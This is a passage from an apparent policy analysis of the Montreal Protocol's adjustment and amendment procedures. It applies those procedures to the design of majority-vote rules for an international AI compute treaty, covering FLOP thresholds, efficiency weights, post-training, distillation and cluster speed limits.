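The 2018 adjustment, which the parties adopted in Quito, relaxed the HCFC rules. Under the 2007 text, developed countries could use their 0.5% allowance after 2020 only to service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that already existed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* added three uses:

- servicing fire-fighting equipment that existed on 1 January 2020;
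- solvents for making rocket engines;
- medical sprays for the specialised treatment of burns.

Developing countries got the same additions for their own allowance, which begins in 2030.

The allowances stayed at 0.5% and 2.5%. A country with a cap of 580 weighted tonnes could still consume only 2.9 tonnes a year, but it could now use them for more purposes. The parties also added an exemption for uses they agree are essential, which lets a country exceed its allowance if the parties first decide to permit it.

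In 2007 the parties had agreed to consider essential uses of HCFCs by 2015 for developed countries and by 2020 for developing ones. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* gives the technical grounds for the change. The treaty's technology panel had reported in 2018 that laboratories would still need HCFCs after 2020, and that developed countries would need them for fire-fighting equipment and a few specialised applications. In the same decision, the parties encouraged the development of alternatives for rocket engines and burns treatment, and asked the panel to report in 2023 and 2027 on alternatives and remaining stocks.

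The adjustment took effect on 21 June 2019, six months before the 2020 limit. Without it, a country that serviced old fire-fighting systems with newly made HCFCs would have broken the treaty from January 2020. The loosening was small and practical, but it shows that the parties do use Article 2(9) to relax limits, which the words "adjustments and reductions" leave unclear. A relaxation binds through the same procedure as a cut, so a government that wants strict limits has no guarantee that later meetings will keep them.

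### Whether the parties have ever voted

The parties have adopted changes under Article 2(9), as the UN announced in *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment by the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* and *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). Bastid-Burdeau and Fitzmaurice (2023) nevertheless wrote in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, a report for the Institut de Droit international (a learned society of international lawyers), that the article "has never been used". Their statement can be true only of the vote that the article allows as a last resort.

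*Obstructionist Tactics in Decision-Making* (2024), a campaign brief on the UN plastics treaty negotiations, cites the scholar Luke Kemp's finding that the parties to the Montreal Protocol took every decision by consensus through 2016. Six of the seven adjustment meetings fall within that period. The evidence for the seventh, in 2018, is thinner because the UN's notice records that the parties adopted the adjustment but not how they reached the decision, though no known source reports a vote.

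The environmental news site Grist seems to contradict this, writing in 2025 that the Montreal Protocol "didn't vote on anything until 2016", which implies a vote that year. Grist most likely misread Kemp's finding, which covers a period ending in 2016. The main event of that year was the adoption of the Kigali Amendment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), a detailed account of the meeting, describes heated talks that ended in agreement at 6:54 on a Saturday morning. In any case, the parties adopted no adjustments in 2016, so any vote that year could not have been on one.

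The binding majority vote has almost certainly never produced an adjustment. The record does show that states will accept new limits without ratifying them, at least when they agreed to those limits at the meeting. Nobody knows whether an important producer would obey a limit it had voted against.

### Does the possibility of a vote produce consensus?

A majority-vote rule can affect negotiations even when no one calls a vote, because a government that rejects a compromise may be outvoted and end up with something worse. Suppose the current phase-out date is 2030, most states want 2015, and a group of producers wants no change. If every state must agree, the producers can keep the 2030 date by rejecting every proposal. If the majority has enough votes to impose 2015, the producers do better by offering 2020. The majority may accept, because it needs the producers to carry out the decision.

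*Obstructionist Tactics in Decision-Making* uses this argument to defend voting rules in the plastics negotiations. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, made the same argument to Grist, saying that consensus works only because states know that a vote could follow. Bastid-Burdeau and Fitzmaurice are more cautious, writing only that one cannot rule out that the voting option helps states reach consensus.

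Supporters often compare the ozone treaty with the UN climate convention. The drafters of the convention's rules of procedure included a two-thirds vote as a last resort. According to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, they borrowed from earlier treaties, including the ozone treaties. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers blocked the provision, so governments have had to decide by consensus ever since, and global emissions have kept rising. Kemp's *Framework for the future* compares the two ways of deciding and concludes that majority voting would be quicker and more effective for the climate talks.

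The comparison is only suggestive, because the two treaties differ in far more than their voting rules. The climate treaty has to address fossil fuels, which supply most of the world's energy, while the ozone treaty began with a handful of chemicals. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher who supports voting in the climate talks, told Grist that the lack of voting was "not the number one reason" for the talks' slow progress.

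Other cases are mixed. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, need consensus to list a new chemical, and a few of them kept asbestos off the list for 17 years. In 2023 other governments proposed a new list to which a three-quarters majority could add chemicals. Opponents raised points of order, appealed against the chair's rulings and demanded secret ballots. When the vote came, the proposal fell seven votes short. The opponents had not compromised even though a vote was possible, perhaps because they expected to win it.

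Opposition can also continue after a vote. In 2025, more than 60 countries at the International Maritime Organization outvoted 16 others to approve a target for cutting shipping emissions. The Trump administration opposed the plan, and governments then postponed its formal adoption by a year.

In Vienna in 1995, the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved the HCFC factor less than a third of the way towards the stricter option of 2.1% and left the 2030 phase-out date unchanged. If the threat of a vote influenced the outcome, it did little for the states that wanted faster cuts. Those states may have lacked the two-thirds majority needed to make the threat credible.

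At their meeting in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new atmospheric monitoring stations or on proposals to strengthen the treaty's institutions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They will return to the institutional proposals next year. Both matters required ordinary decisions rather than adjustments, but the parties could have voted on them too.

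Practical obstacles also weaken the threat of a vote. At the 2016 meeting, officials had approved the credentials of only 95 of the 142 countries present, and let the rest take part provisionally. The secretariat warned that countries that failed to submit credentials at future meetings could lose the right to vote. If someone had called a vote, opponents could have first disputed who was entitled to take part, as a delegate did in 2023 at UN talks on a science panel for chemicals.

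The argument is hard to test further with the available evidence, because the record would show consensus without a vote whether the threat of a vote worked or the parties agreed for other reasons. The list of adjustments also includes only proposals that succeeded, since those that lacked support left no text behind. The most useful evidence would be accounts by negotiators who conceded on a particular adjustment because they had counted the votes against them. Without such accounts, it is reasonable to think that the voting rule discouraged lone holdouts, but not to credit it with the treaty's results.

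### What else made agreement possible

The parties negotiated under favourable conditions, and anyone copying the clause for AI has to consider how much of its success came from those conditions. The most important was probably that substitutes became available. In the 1980s, alternatives to CFCs either did not exist or seemed too expensive, recalls Birmpili, a former head of the Ozone Secretariat, who argues that the Protocol itself gave companies the signal to invest in them. DeSombre adds that the change eventually cost far less than many people had predicted.

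This helps explain the sequence of adjustments. The parties set a limit, companies developed alternatives, and the next cut became easier to accept. The process depended on those alternatives, and where they came slowly, as with methyl bromide for some crops, the parties kept exemptions.

DeSombre also considers ozone an unusually easy case because the chemicals were specific, human-made and more limited in their uses than the causes of most environmental problems. Birmpili describes a larger task, with ozone-depleting substances in thousands of products across 240 sectors. Both accounts can be right because the chemicals had many users but few makers, about 15 at the outset by the Stimson Center's count, so governments could enforce a limit at a few factories. The leading manufacturers could also sell the replacements, which gave them a commercial reason to accept further cuts.

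The bans on trade with countries outside the treaty made it costly to stay out. In 1997 the parties extended the bans to methyl bromide and agreed on a licensing system for imports and exports. Since every country has now joined, the bans matter mainly as a deterrent to leaving. Enforcement was still imperfect. DeSombre describes a thriving black market in the 1990s and quotes a Friends of the Earth representative who complained that forecasts of the ozone layer's recovery ignored smuggling.

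The Multilateral Fund dealt with a different problem, which was that developing countries had done little to cause the damage and had more urgent uses for their money. Governments refill the Fund every three years, and agreed on $450 million for 2012–2014, $507.5 million for 2015–2017 and $540 million for 2018–2020.

A tighter limit costs money long after the meeting that adopts it, so donors have had to keep renewing the funding promise that accompanied the 2007 HCFC schedule. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is carried over from earlier funding rounds. The funding period ends the day before the 2007 adjustment cuts developing countries' HCFC limit to zero, apart from a small allowance for servicing and other permitted uses.

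## Why new chemicals needed full amendments

None of the adjustments since 1990 added a chemical to the treaty. HCFCs, methyl bromide and HFCs all came in by amendment, which required ratification, the formal consent a state gives after whatever approval its own law requires. Governments let a two-thirds majority decide how fast they must give up a listed chemical, but not which chemicals to list.

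### The amendment procedure

Article 2(10) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* covers two decisions: whether to add a chemical to the annexes or remove one, and what limits to put on it. The parties must base both decisions on the same expert assessments they use for adjustments, but they must also follow the amendment procedure in Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, the parent treaty. Both the listing of a new chemical and its first limits therefore need ratification. Removing a chemical from an annex also takes an amendment, even though a majority can loosen its limits by adjustment.

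The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9* gives the full procedure, which runs as follows for a protocol:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and the secretariat sends the text to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting for or against can adopt the text. (An amendment to the Convention itself needs three-quarters.)
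3. The depositary submits the text to all parties for ratification.
4. The amendment enters into force 90 days after two-thirds of the protocol's parties have ratified it, unless the protocol provides otherwise, and only between the states that have accepted it. Any other party joins 90 days after its own ratification.

Under the voting rules, an amendment is easier to adopt than an adjustment because it does not need separate majorities of developing and developed countries. At a full meeting, 25 developed countries can block an adjustment, but they could not stop 132 other parties from adopting an amendment. They would also have less reason to oppose an amendment, since they could decline to ratify it.

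The parties have used the words "unless the protocol provides otherwise" to bring amendments into force sooner. The two-thirds rule would have required 38 ratifications in 1990, according to Gehring's *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (2007), but the parties wrote 20 into the London Amendment. They have kept to 20 ever since, although two-thirds of today's membership would be 132. The lower number lets an amendment take effect earlier for the parties that ratify it, but doesn't bind the others.

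### Majority rule over pace, consent over subject

Gehring argues that states accepted majority decisions on adjustments, but not on adding new chemicals, because the political risk of adjustments was limited. When governments agreed to the adjustment clause, they knew which chemicals it covered and expected to phase them out in the foreseeable future.

The 1987 list had only eight chemicals, the five CFCs and three halons that still make up Annex A in *The Montreal Protocol* (2019). A government could ask its industry what losing all eight would cost and treat the answer as roughly the most a majority could make it lose, though the cost also depended on how soon the cuts came. A power to add chemicals has no such limit. A majority could pick a chemical that mattered to only one country's exports, or one that no company had yet invented.

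This explanation is persuasive, but it assumes that governments foresaw limits stricter than those in the original treaty. The 1987 limits only cut CFC consumption to half its 1986 level and froze halon consumption. A government that thought it would never have to do more than this gave the majority more power than it realized.

Whether a change needs an amendment also depends on its form, not its burden. To control bromochloromethane, a single solvent, the parties had to adopt an amendment in 1999 and then ratify it. In 2007 they brought forward developing countries' HCFC phase-out by ten years without ratification, though this probably cost those countries far more. A rule based on cost would better match governments' worries, but they would argue at every meeting about which proposals needed an amendment, whereas anyone can check whether a chemical is on a list.

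The original treaty was less clear about this than the present one. A second part of Article 2(10), which the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) still prints in brackets, provided that a decision to add a chemical became "effective" once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. This clause probably only repeated the majority needed for adoption, because the first part of the paragraph already required the Article 9 procedure, which includes ratification. Read alone, though, it seems to let a two-thirds vote add a chemical. The parties never tested that reading. They added the next chemicals by an amendment that needed ratification, and deleted the clause in the same text.

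Binding votes have remained unusual even for changing the pace of existing controls. As of 2007, Gehring knew of no other treaty system that had copied the adjustment procedure, and thought the procedure might have gone "a step too far".

### Two routes from one meeting

In London in June 1990 the parties used both procedures at once, which allows a direct comparison of their speed.

| | Adjustments | Amendment |
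|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | The CFCs and halons of the 1987 list | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform |
| Adopted | 29 June 1990 | 29 June 1990 |
| Ratifications needed | None | 20 |
| In force | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 |
| Time from adoption | 251 days | 773 days |
| Parties bound | All | Only those that ratified |

The amendment took three times as long. It could have come into force on 1 January 1992, but the twentieth ratification it needed did not arrive until that May. It came into force less than five months before its first limits, on the extra CFCs and on methyl chloroform, began to apply in January 1993. By the end of July 1993, 65 parties had ratified it, according to the Handbook.

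In its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991), the Council of the European Communities approved only the amendment, because the adjustments needed no approval. The adjustments had already bound the Community for nine months.

The London Amendment added chemicals and extended the adjustment power to them. This took two small edits, both in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990). One widened the definition of "controlled substance" to include the new Annex B, and the other let the parties adjust that annex's ozone-depleting potentials. In Copenhagen in November 1992, fifteen weeks after the amendment entered into force, the parties used the new power to move the end date for methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996. The London schedule would have let a developed country consume a total of 4.3 times its 1989 amount between 1996 and 2004. The adjustment cut that to zero, apart from essential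 uses.

In general, an amendment must bring a new chemical under control before the parties can change its limits by adjustment. Naming the chemical in the treaty is not enough. The London Amendment listed HCFCs as "transitional substances", so countries had to report data on them but faced no limits. Because HCFCs were not "controlled substances", the parties could not have limited them by adjustment. The Copenhagen Amendment put HCFCs under control, and the parties then used adjustments to tighten the limits in 1995 and 2007 and relax them in 2018.

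An amendment can also leave some of the first limits to a later vote. The Copenhagen Amendment set HCFC limits for developed countries but did not set the dates for developing countries. The parties set those dates by adjustment in 1995, under a paragraph the amendment had added for this purpose. States that ratified the amendment had therefore consented in advance to a method by which a majority might choose their dates.

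### Five amendments, five memberships

The parties have amended the Protocol five times. Each amendment took about 19 to 27 months to enter into force. The last column gives Gehring's count of the parties bound by each amendment in November 2004, when the Protocol had 188 parties.

| Amendment | Adopted | In force | Main additions | Parties bound, November 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | June 1990 | August 1992 | Ten CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform; the Multilateral Fund | 175 |
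| Copenhagen | November 1992 | June 1994 | Limits on HCFCs, hydrobromofluorocarbons and methyl bromide | 164 |
| Montreal | September 1997 | November 1999 | No new chemical; trade ban on methyl bromide, licensing of trade | 121 |
| Beijing | December 1999 | February 2002 | Bromochloromethane | 84 |
| Kigali | October 2016 | January 2019 | HFCs | – |

The Copenhagen Amendment took effect years before some large countries joined it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists the date on which each party accepted it. Canada's ratification on 16 March 1994, two weeks after that of the United States, was the twentieth, and the amendment took effect 90 days later. India and China joined in 2003, Russia in December 2005 and Kazakhstan in June 2011, more than eighteen years after the Copenhagen meeting. Nearly all countries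 eventually joined, and the amendment now has 197 parties, but for a decade its limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide did not cover the two most populous countries.

Gehring points out that this patchwork also makes it hard for states to tell what obligations they have to each other. In 2004, two neighbouring states could both belong to the Protocol but share only the 1987 rules on CFCs and halons, as adjusted, because one of them had ratified none of the amendments.

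### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs became a problem partly because the Protocol worked. They do not harm ozone, so companies used them to replace CFCs and then HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing note for the agreement's tenth anniversary.

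The parties could not limit HFCs by adjustment for two reasons. First, HFCs were in none of the annexes, and Article 2(9) applies only to controlled substances. Second, the Protocol's limits were measured in tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential, which is effectively zero for HFCs. A country's weighted total would have been zero whether it used 100 tonnes of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant in car air conditioners, or a million tonnes. Limits on HFCs therefore needed a second scale, based on global warming potential. HFC-134a has a global warming potential of 1,430, so 100 tonnes count as 143,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

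Some governments might also have objected that an ozone treaty should not regulate the climate. The Secretariat's note finds the legal basis in the Vienna Convention, which obliges states to protect health and the environment from harmful effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. It also argues that, in practice, the Protocol already controlled the production and consumption of similar chemicals, often used in the same equipment, and that this method suited HFCs better than the climate treaties' limits on emissions. Even if both arguments are right, a government that joined in 1987 to save the ozone layer had not agreed to them, and extending the treaty to HFCs was the sort of change states had kept the right to refuse.

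Negotiations took seven years. At the 2016 growth rate of 10% to 15% a year, HFC consumption would have almost doubled over that time at the low end and grown by a factor of about 2.7 at the high end. In April 2016 the parties still had four rival proposals from 41 governments, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016). That month the parties asked the secretariat to show, article by article, how each proposal would change the treaty. They reached agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, after an all-night session.

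The compromise gave countries different schedules. Developed countries began their cuts in 2019 and must reach 85% below their baselines by 2036. Most developing countries froze consumption in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it 80%. A smaller group, which includes India and several Gulf states, starts in 2028 and must cut consumption 85% by 2047.

The amendment again needed 20 ratifications, and the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017) records that it met the conditions for entry into force on 17 November 2017. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed and the day the first cuts began. By October 2026, ten years after its adoption, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it. They represent over 92% of the world's population, but the other 23 parties had still not ratified.

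The Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. But the amendment route was slow. In 2007 the parties were able to speed up the HCFC phase-out within months, which pushed more users towards HFCs, but they took twelve years to put the first limits on HFCs.

The Kigali Amendment allowed adjustments in the new area it regulated, as the London Amendment had. Its text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), adds a clause to Article 2(9) that lets the parties adjust the global warming potentials of HFCs, HCFCs and the five original CFCs.

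The figures for CFCs there still matter, even though hardly anyone makes CFCs anymore, because they help set the HFC baselines. For most developed countries, the HFC baseline includes 15% of the old HCFC cap, which includes 2.8% of 1989 CFC consumption. CFC-12 has a global warming potential of 10,900, so a country that consumed 10,000 tonnes of it in 1989 gets 10,000 × 0.028 × 10,900 × 0.15, or about 458,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, added to its HFC baseline. If the parties raised the figure for CFC-12 by a tenth, the baseline would grow by almost 46,000 tonnes, and the country could use more HFCs. A majority can therefore loosen a current limit by revising the figure for a chemical that the treaty phased out decades ago.

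### Adjustments and parties that never ratified

If a party never ratifies the amendment that added a chemical, and the other parties later adjust that chemical's limits, does the adjustment bind that party? Drafters of treaties with both procedures often overlook this question.

Under two official texts, adjustments seem to bind even parties that have not ratified the amendment being adjusted. Article 2(9) makes adjustments "binding on all Parties", with no exception. The Vienna adjustments included new limits on HCFCs, and in February 1996 the United Nations, as depositary, announced that they would enter into force "for all Parties". China, India and Russia had not yet ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, which had introduced HCFC limits.

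Adjustments bind "All Parties", but probably only by changing rules each party already has. They therefore could not limit new chemicals for a party that had not ratified the amendment adding them. The main authority is Article 9(5) of the Vienna Convention, under which an amendment applies only "between parties having accepted" it. In the 1993 Handbook, square brackets mark the parts of the 1987 text that the London Amendment ended only for states that had ratified it. Other parties kept the old definition of a "controlled substance" as one in Annex A, so for them adjustments can change limits only on the original CFCs and halons.

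The wording of the Vienna adjustment supports this reading. To lower the HCFC cap, it replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in Article 2F. The Copenhagen Amendment had added that article, so the treaty as it applied to Russia had no such number to replace until Russia ratified the amendment in 2005. The depositary's phrase is best read as a statement about timing, because a depositary passes on the parties' decisions and cannot extend them to states that have not accepted the underlying rule.

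The London Amendment also provides for members that stay outside some limits. Article 4(9), which it added, requires parties trading in a chemical to treat any state that "has not agreed to be bound" by that chemical's limits as a non-member. This rule would make little sense if the next adjustment bound such a state anyway. It also gives reluctant states a reason to ratify, because until they do, the bans on trade with non-members apply to them for that chemical. For HFCs, those bans start in 2033.

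No known decision of the parties or court judgment settles the point, so the answer rests on the texts. It has practical consequences. Developing countries had to freeze their methyl bromide use from January 2002, under a limit that the parties had set by adjustment. China's ratification of the Copenhagen Amendment took effect only in July 2003, so the freeze did not bind China for its first year and a half. Similarly, if the parties tightened the HFC limits now, the 23 parties that have not joined the Kigali Amendment would not have to comply.

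On its face, however, Article 2(9) lets those 23 parties vote on the change, because it counts all "Parties present and voting" and does not exclude those that the result will not bind. The London Amendment created another problem by replacing the voting rule itself. A party that had not ratified the amendment could argue that the old consumption test still decided which adjustments bound that party. A consensus met both the old test and the new one, which may be another reason the parties never called a vote.

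The drafters of a compute treaty could avoid these doubts by stating in the adjustment clause that a change binds only the parties already bound by the provision it alters, and that only those parties may vote on it. They would still have to decide what counts as a new subject, because compute has no list of chemicals to mark the boundary.

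## Choosing which parts of a compute rule a vote may change

The drafters of a compute treaty have no list of chemicals to mark where majority power ends, so they have to draw the boundary themselves. Because no AI treaty has an adjustment clause yet, they can rely only on experience with the Montreal Protocol and on untested proposals.

### Limits, counting rules and subjects

A compute rule has three kinds of content, and each has a counterpart in the ozone treaty:

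- **The limit** is the number itself, such as 10^25 FLOP. It corresponds to a cap on the consumption of a chemical.
- **The counting rules** settle which operations go into a model's total and how heavily each counts. They correspond to ozone-depleting potentials.
- **The subject** is the activity that the treaty regulates at all, such as training AI models. It corresponds to the list of controlled substances.

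The simplest way to adapt the Protocol would be to let a vote change limits and counting rules, and to require an amendment that each state must ratify to change which subjects the rule covers. This fits Gehring's explanation that states accepted majority votes because they knew which chemicals a majority could restrict.

The Montreal Protocol's cap on CFCs covered the same chemicals whether it stood at 50% or 15%, so tightening it mostly meant deeper cuts for the same industries. A compute threshold also determines who falls under the rule. If the parties lower it from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP, the rule reaches companies and perhaps universities that had no reason to follow the negotiations. A vote on the number can therefore widen the treaty almost as much as adding a new chemical would widen the Protocol. A state that wants to know its worst case needs a floor below which a vote cannot lower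 the threshold.

### How far apart the proposed limits are

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four of them, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, give numerical limits. Some limits apply to total training compute and others to the speed of a cluster, which is how many operations per second a group of linked chips can perform.

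| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Cluster forbidden above (FLOP per second) | Cluster licensed or monitored above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

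The strictest ban starts at a thousandth of the compute that the loosest bans allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training such a model again, while under Miotti's or Aguirre's a developer could train one without crossing the licensing threshold for training compute.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low number as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to build a dangerous system. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The team set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and it expects the parties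 to modify all these numbers "as needed".

Those two words would let a majority make a ban much stricter than a member had agreed to. A government that ratified a ban at 10^27 FLOP, expecting it to affect a few of its largest companies, could find itself bound by one at 10^24. The starting thresholds in these drafts differ by a factor of a thousand, so treaty negotiators cannot assume that members share a rough idea of where the number might end up.

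### Multiplying compute by an efficiency factor

One way to keep a compute rule current is to fix the limit and change the weight of each operation, as the ozone parties can do with a chemical's potential. Suppose a treaty multiplies a run's raw compute *C* by an efficiency factor *w*, and forbids the run if the product exceeds a limit *L*. A run is legal when

*w* × *C* ≤ *L*.

At the start, *w* is 1 and *L* is 10^25. A developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is legal. Later the parties find that developers need only a third as much compute to reach the same capability, and they vote to raise *w* to 3. An identical run now counts as 1.5 × 10^25 and breaks the rule.

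Dividing both sides by *w* gives *C* ≤ *L*/*w*, so the largest legal run has fallen to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The parties would have got the same result by leaving *w* at 1 and cutting *L* to that figure. If a treaty required ratification to change *L* but let a majority change *w*, the majority could avoid ratification by changing *w* instead.

The factors in a compute rule differ from ozone-depleting potentials in several ways. Lowering methyl bromide's potential in 1995 barely affected how much of it countries could use, because their baselines fell in proportion. A compute limit is an absolute number with no baseline that adjusts along with the factor, so a new factor has its full effect.

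A chemical's effect on ozone is also a stable physical property, so further research should make estimates of it more accurate. Algorithmic efficiency, by contrast, changes over time and differs between developers at any given time. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

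Suppose two developers each use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model. The first developer's methods are three times as efficient as those of a reference year, and the second's are six times as efficient. Matching their models with the reference-year methods would therefore take 1.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the parties multiply all training compute by a common efficiency factor of 4, both runs count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both are then legal under a limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although the limit was meant to prevent models like the second developer's.

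A separate factor for each developer would fix this, but inspectors would have to know each company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Companies would also have a reason to make their methods look worse than they are. It is also doubtful that one true factor exists, because a new technique may triple efficiency on mathematics and do little for biology.

A general efficiency factor therefore does the same job as the limit and is harder to interpret. Weights that differ between kinds of compute are more useful because they can separate models with the same raw total, which no limit on that total can do. Suppose one model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1 × 10^24 of later reinforcement learning, while another takes 9 × 10^24 of pre-training alone. With equal weights, both total 9 × 10^24 and are legal under a limit of 10^25. If the parties decide that reinforcement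 learning counts triple, the first model's total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the limit, and the second's stays the same.

### Post-training compute

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A treaty that left it out would miss much of what now makes models capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's published figures as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

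Proposals differ on how to regulate further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues would forbid post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their general limit of 10^24. They need a separate limit partly because their draft lets people keep using existing models, including ones far above 10^24, and train them somewhat further. Miotti and colleagues would require a new licence when a modification increases a model's capability, whatever the compute.

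Of the counting rules, the one on post-training compute is best suited to change by vote. Usually the same company does the post-training, on the same kind of chips and the same model, and a state that agreed to limit training can hardly claim surprise. The change is harder to justify when a second company does the additional training. If one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, and another adds 3 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25 although neither firm passed it alone. A vote that introduced cumulative counting would bring the second firm under the treaty for the first time. The original treaty text should therefore say that a model's total includes compute from every developer that trains it, and leave only the weight of the added compute to a vote.

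A compute treaty could also list an input with a weight of zero, as the Protocol does with gases that have no assigned global warming potential yet. Every state would then know before it ratifies that a majority may vote to start counting the input.

### Compute used to answer questions

Inference is the computation that a finished model performs each time someone uses it. More inference can produce better answers, which is a reason to count it, but simply adding it to the training total would give absurd results. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 300 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^11 operations per token and reaches 10^25 operations after some 17 trillion tokens. A service with a million users who each process 50,000 tokens a day would reach that total in eleven months, without the model becoming any more dangerous.

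A sensible limit on inference would need a different measure than a limit on training, perhaps the compute spent on a single task or the number of copies of a model running at once. It would also apply to those who never train models, such as cloud companies and their customers. That makes inference a new subject, so a state should be bound by a limit on it only if that state consents.

The exception is inference used for training. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempted solutions. Developers also use models to write training text, and the EU already counts the compute this takes. Both uses of compute help produce a trained model, so a vote could properly decide how much they count.

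Keeping the rest of inference outside the majority vote could delay a needed change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that researchers know much less about how post-training and inference compute affect performance than about pre-training. If inference turns out to matter most, the parties will need an amendment, and the ozone parties took twelve years after the 2007 adjustment to put the first limits on HFCs.

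### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. How much compute a rule attributes to the student matters a great deal. Suppose a teacher with 300 billion parameters took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of text with the teacher takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the student's own training takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

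| What the rule counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Under a 10^25 limit |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2 × 10^24 | Legal |
| That plus generating the text | 2.6 × 10^24 | Legal |
| That plus the teacher's training | 3.03 × 10^26 | Illegal |

Counting the compute used to generate the text is a modest correction that a vote could make. Counting the teacher's training multiplies the total by more than a hundred and treats a small company as though it had run one of the world's largest training projects. It would also be hard to apply. Ordinary web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text, so almost every new model has some unintended teachers, and the teachers' developers generally keep their training compute secret.

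But a rule that left out the teacher's compute would leave an obvious way around the treaty. The original text should name distillation and define how much of a student's training data must come from one teacher before the rule applies. Votes should then set the share of the teacher's compute that counts toward the student's total. In the example, a share of 1% adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP and leaves the student legal at 5.6 × 10^24, while a share of 3% adds 9 × 10^24 and takes it over the limit. If the original text does not cover distillation, counting the teacher's compute should require an amendment.

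### The speed of a cluster

A limit on FLOP per second restricts which computers people may own or operate, so it could affect those who never train a large model, such as scientists who forecast the weather. A treaty that originally limited only total training compute could not fairly add such a limit by vote. If the original text already includes one, a vote could change its level like that of any other limit.

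The parties would still have to watch how the two limits interact. Miotti and colleagues would forbid clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP per second and training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A cluster running nonstop at the maximum speed would take 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach the training limit. Under Aguirre's limits, a cluster at the maximum speed would take less than four months. If the parties to a treaty like Miotti's cut the training limit to 10^26 FLOP and kept the same speed limit, inspectors would have about four months to notice an illegal run instead of three years.

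The limits of inspection are another reason to set a floor below which a vote cannot lower the threshold. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can still detect most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, mainly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, provided nobody is hiding them. A site with the computing power of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. At full speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. If a majority voted for a threshold that low, inspectors could reliably check the ban only at companies that declared their chips.

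### Replacing compute with perplexity

Changing what the rule measures is the largest change short of a new treaty, and in late 2026 two leading AI companies were arguing about such a change. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a standard for comparing AI developers.

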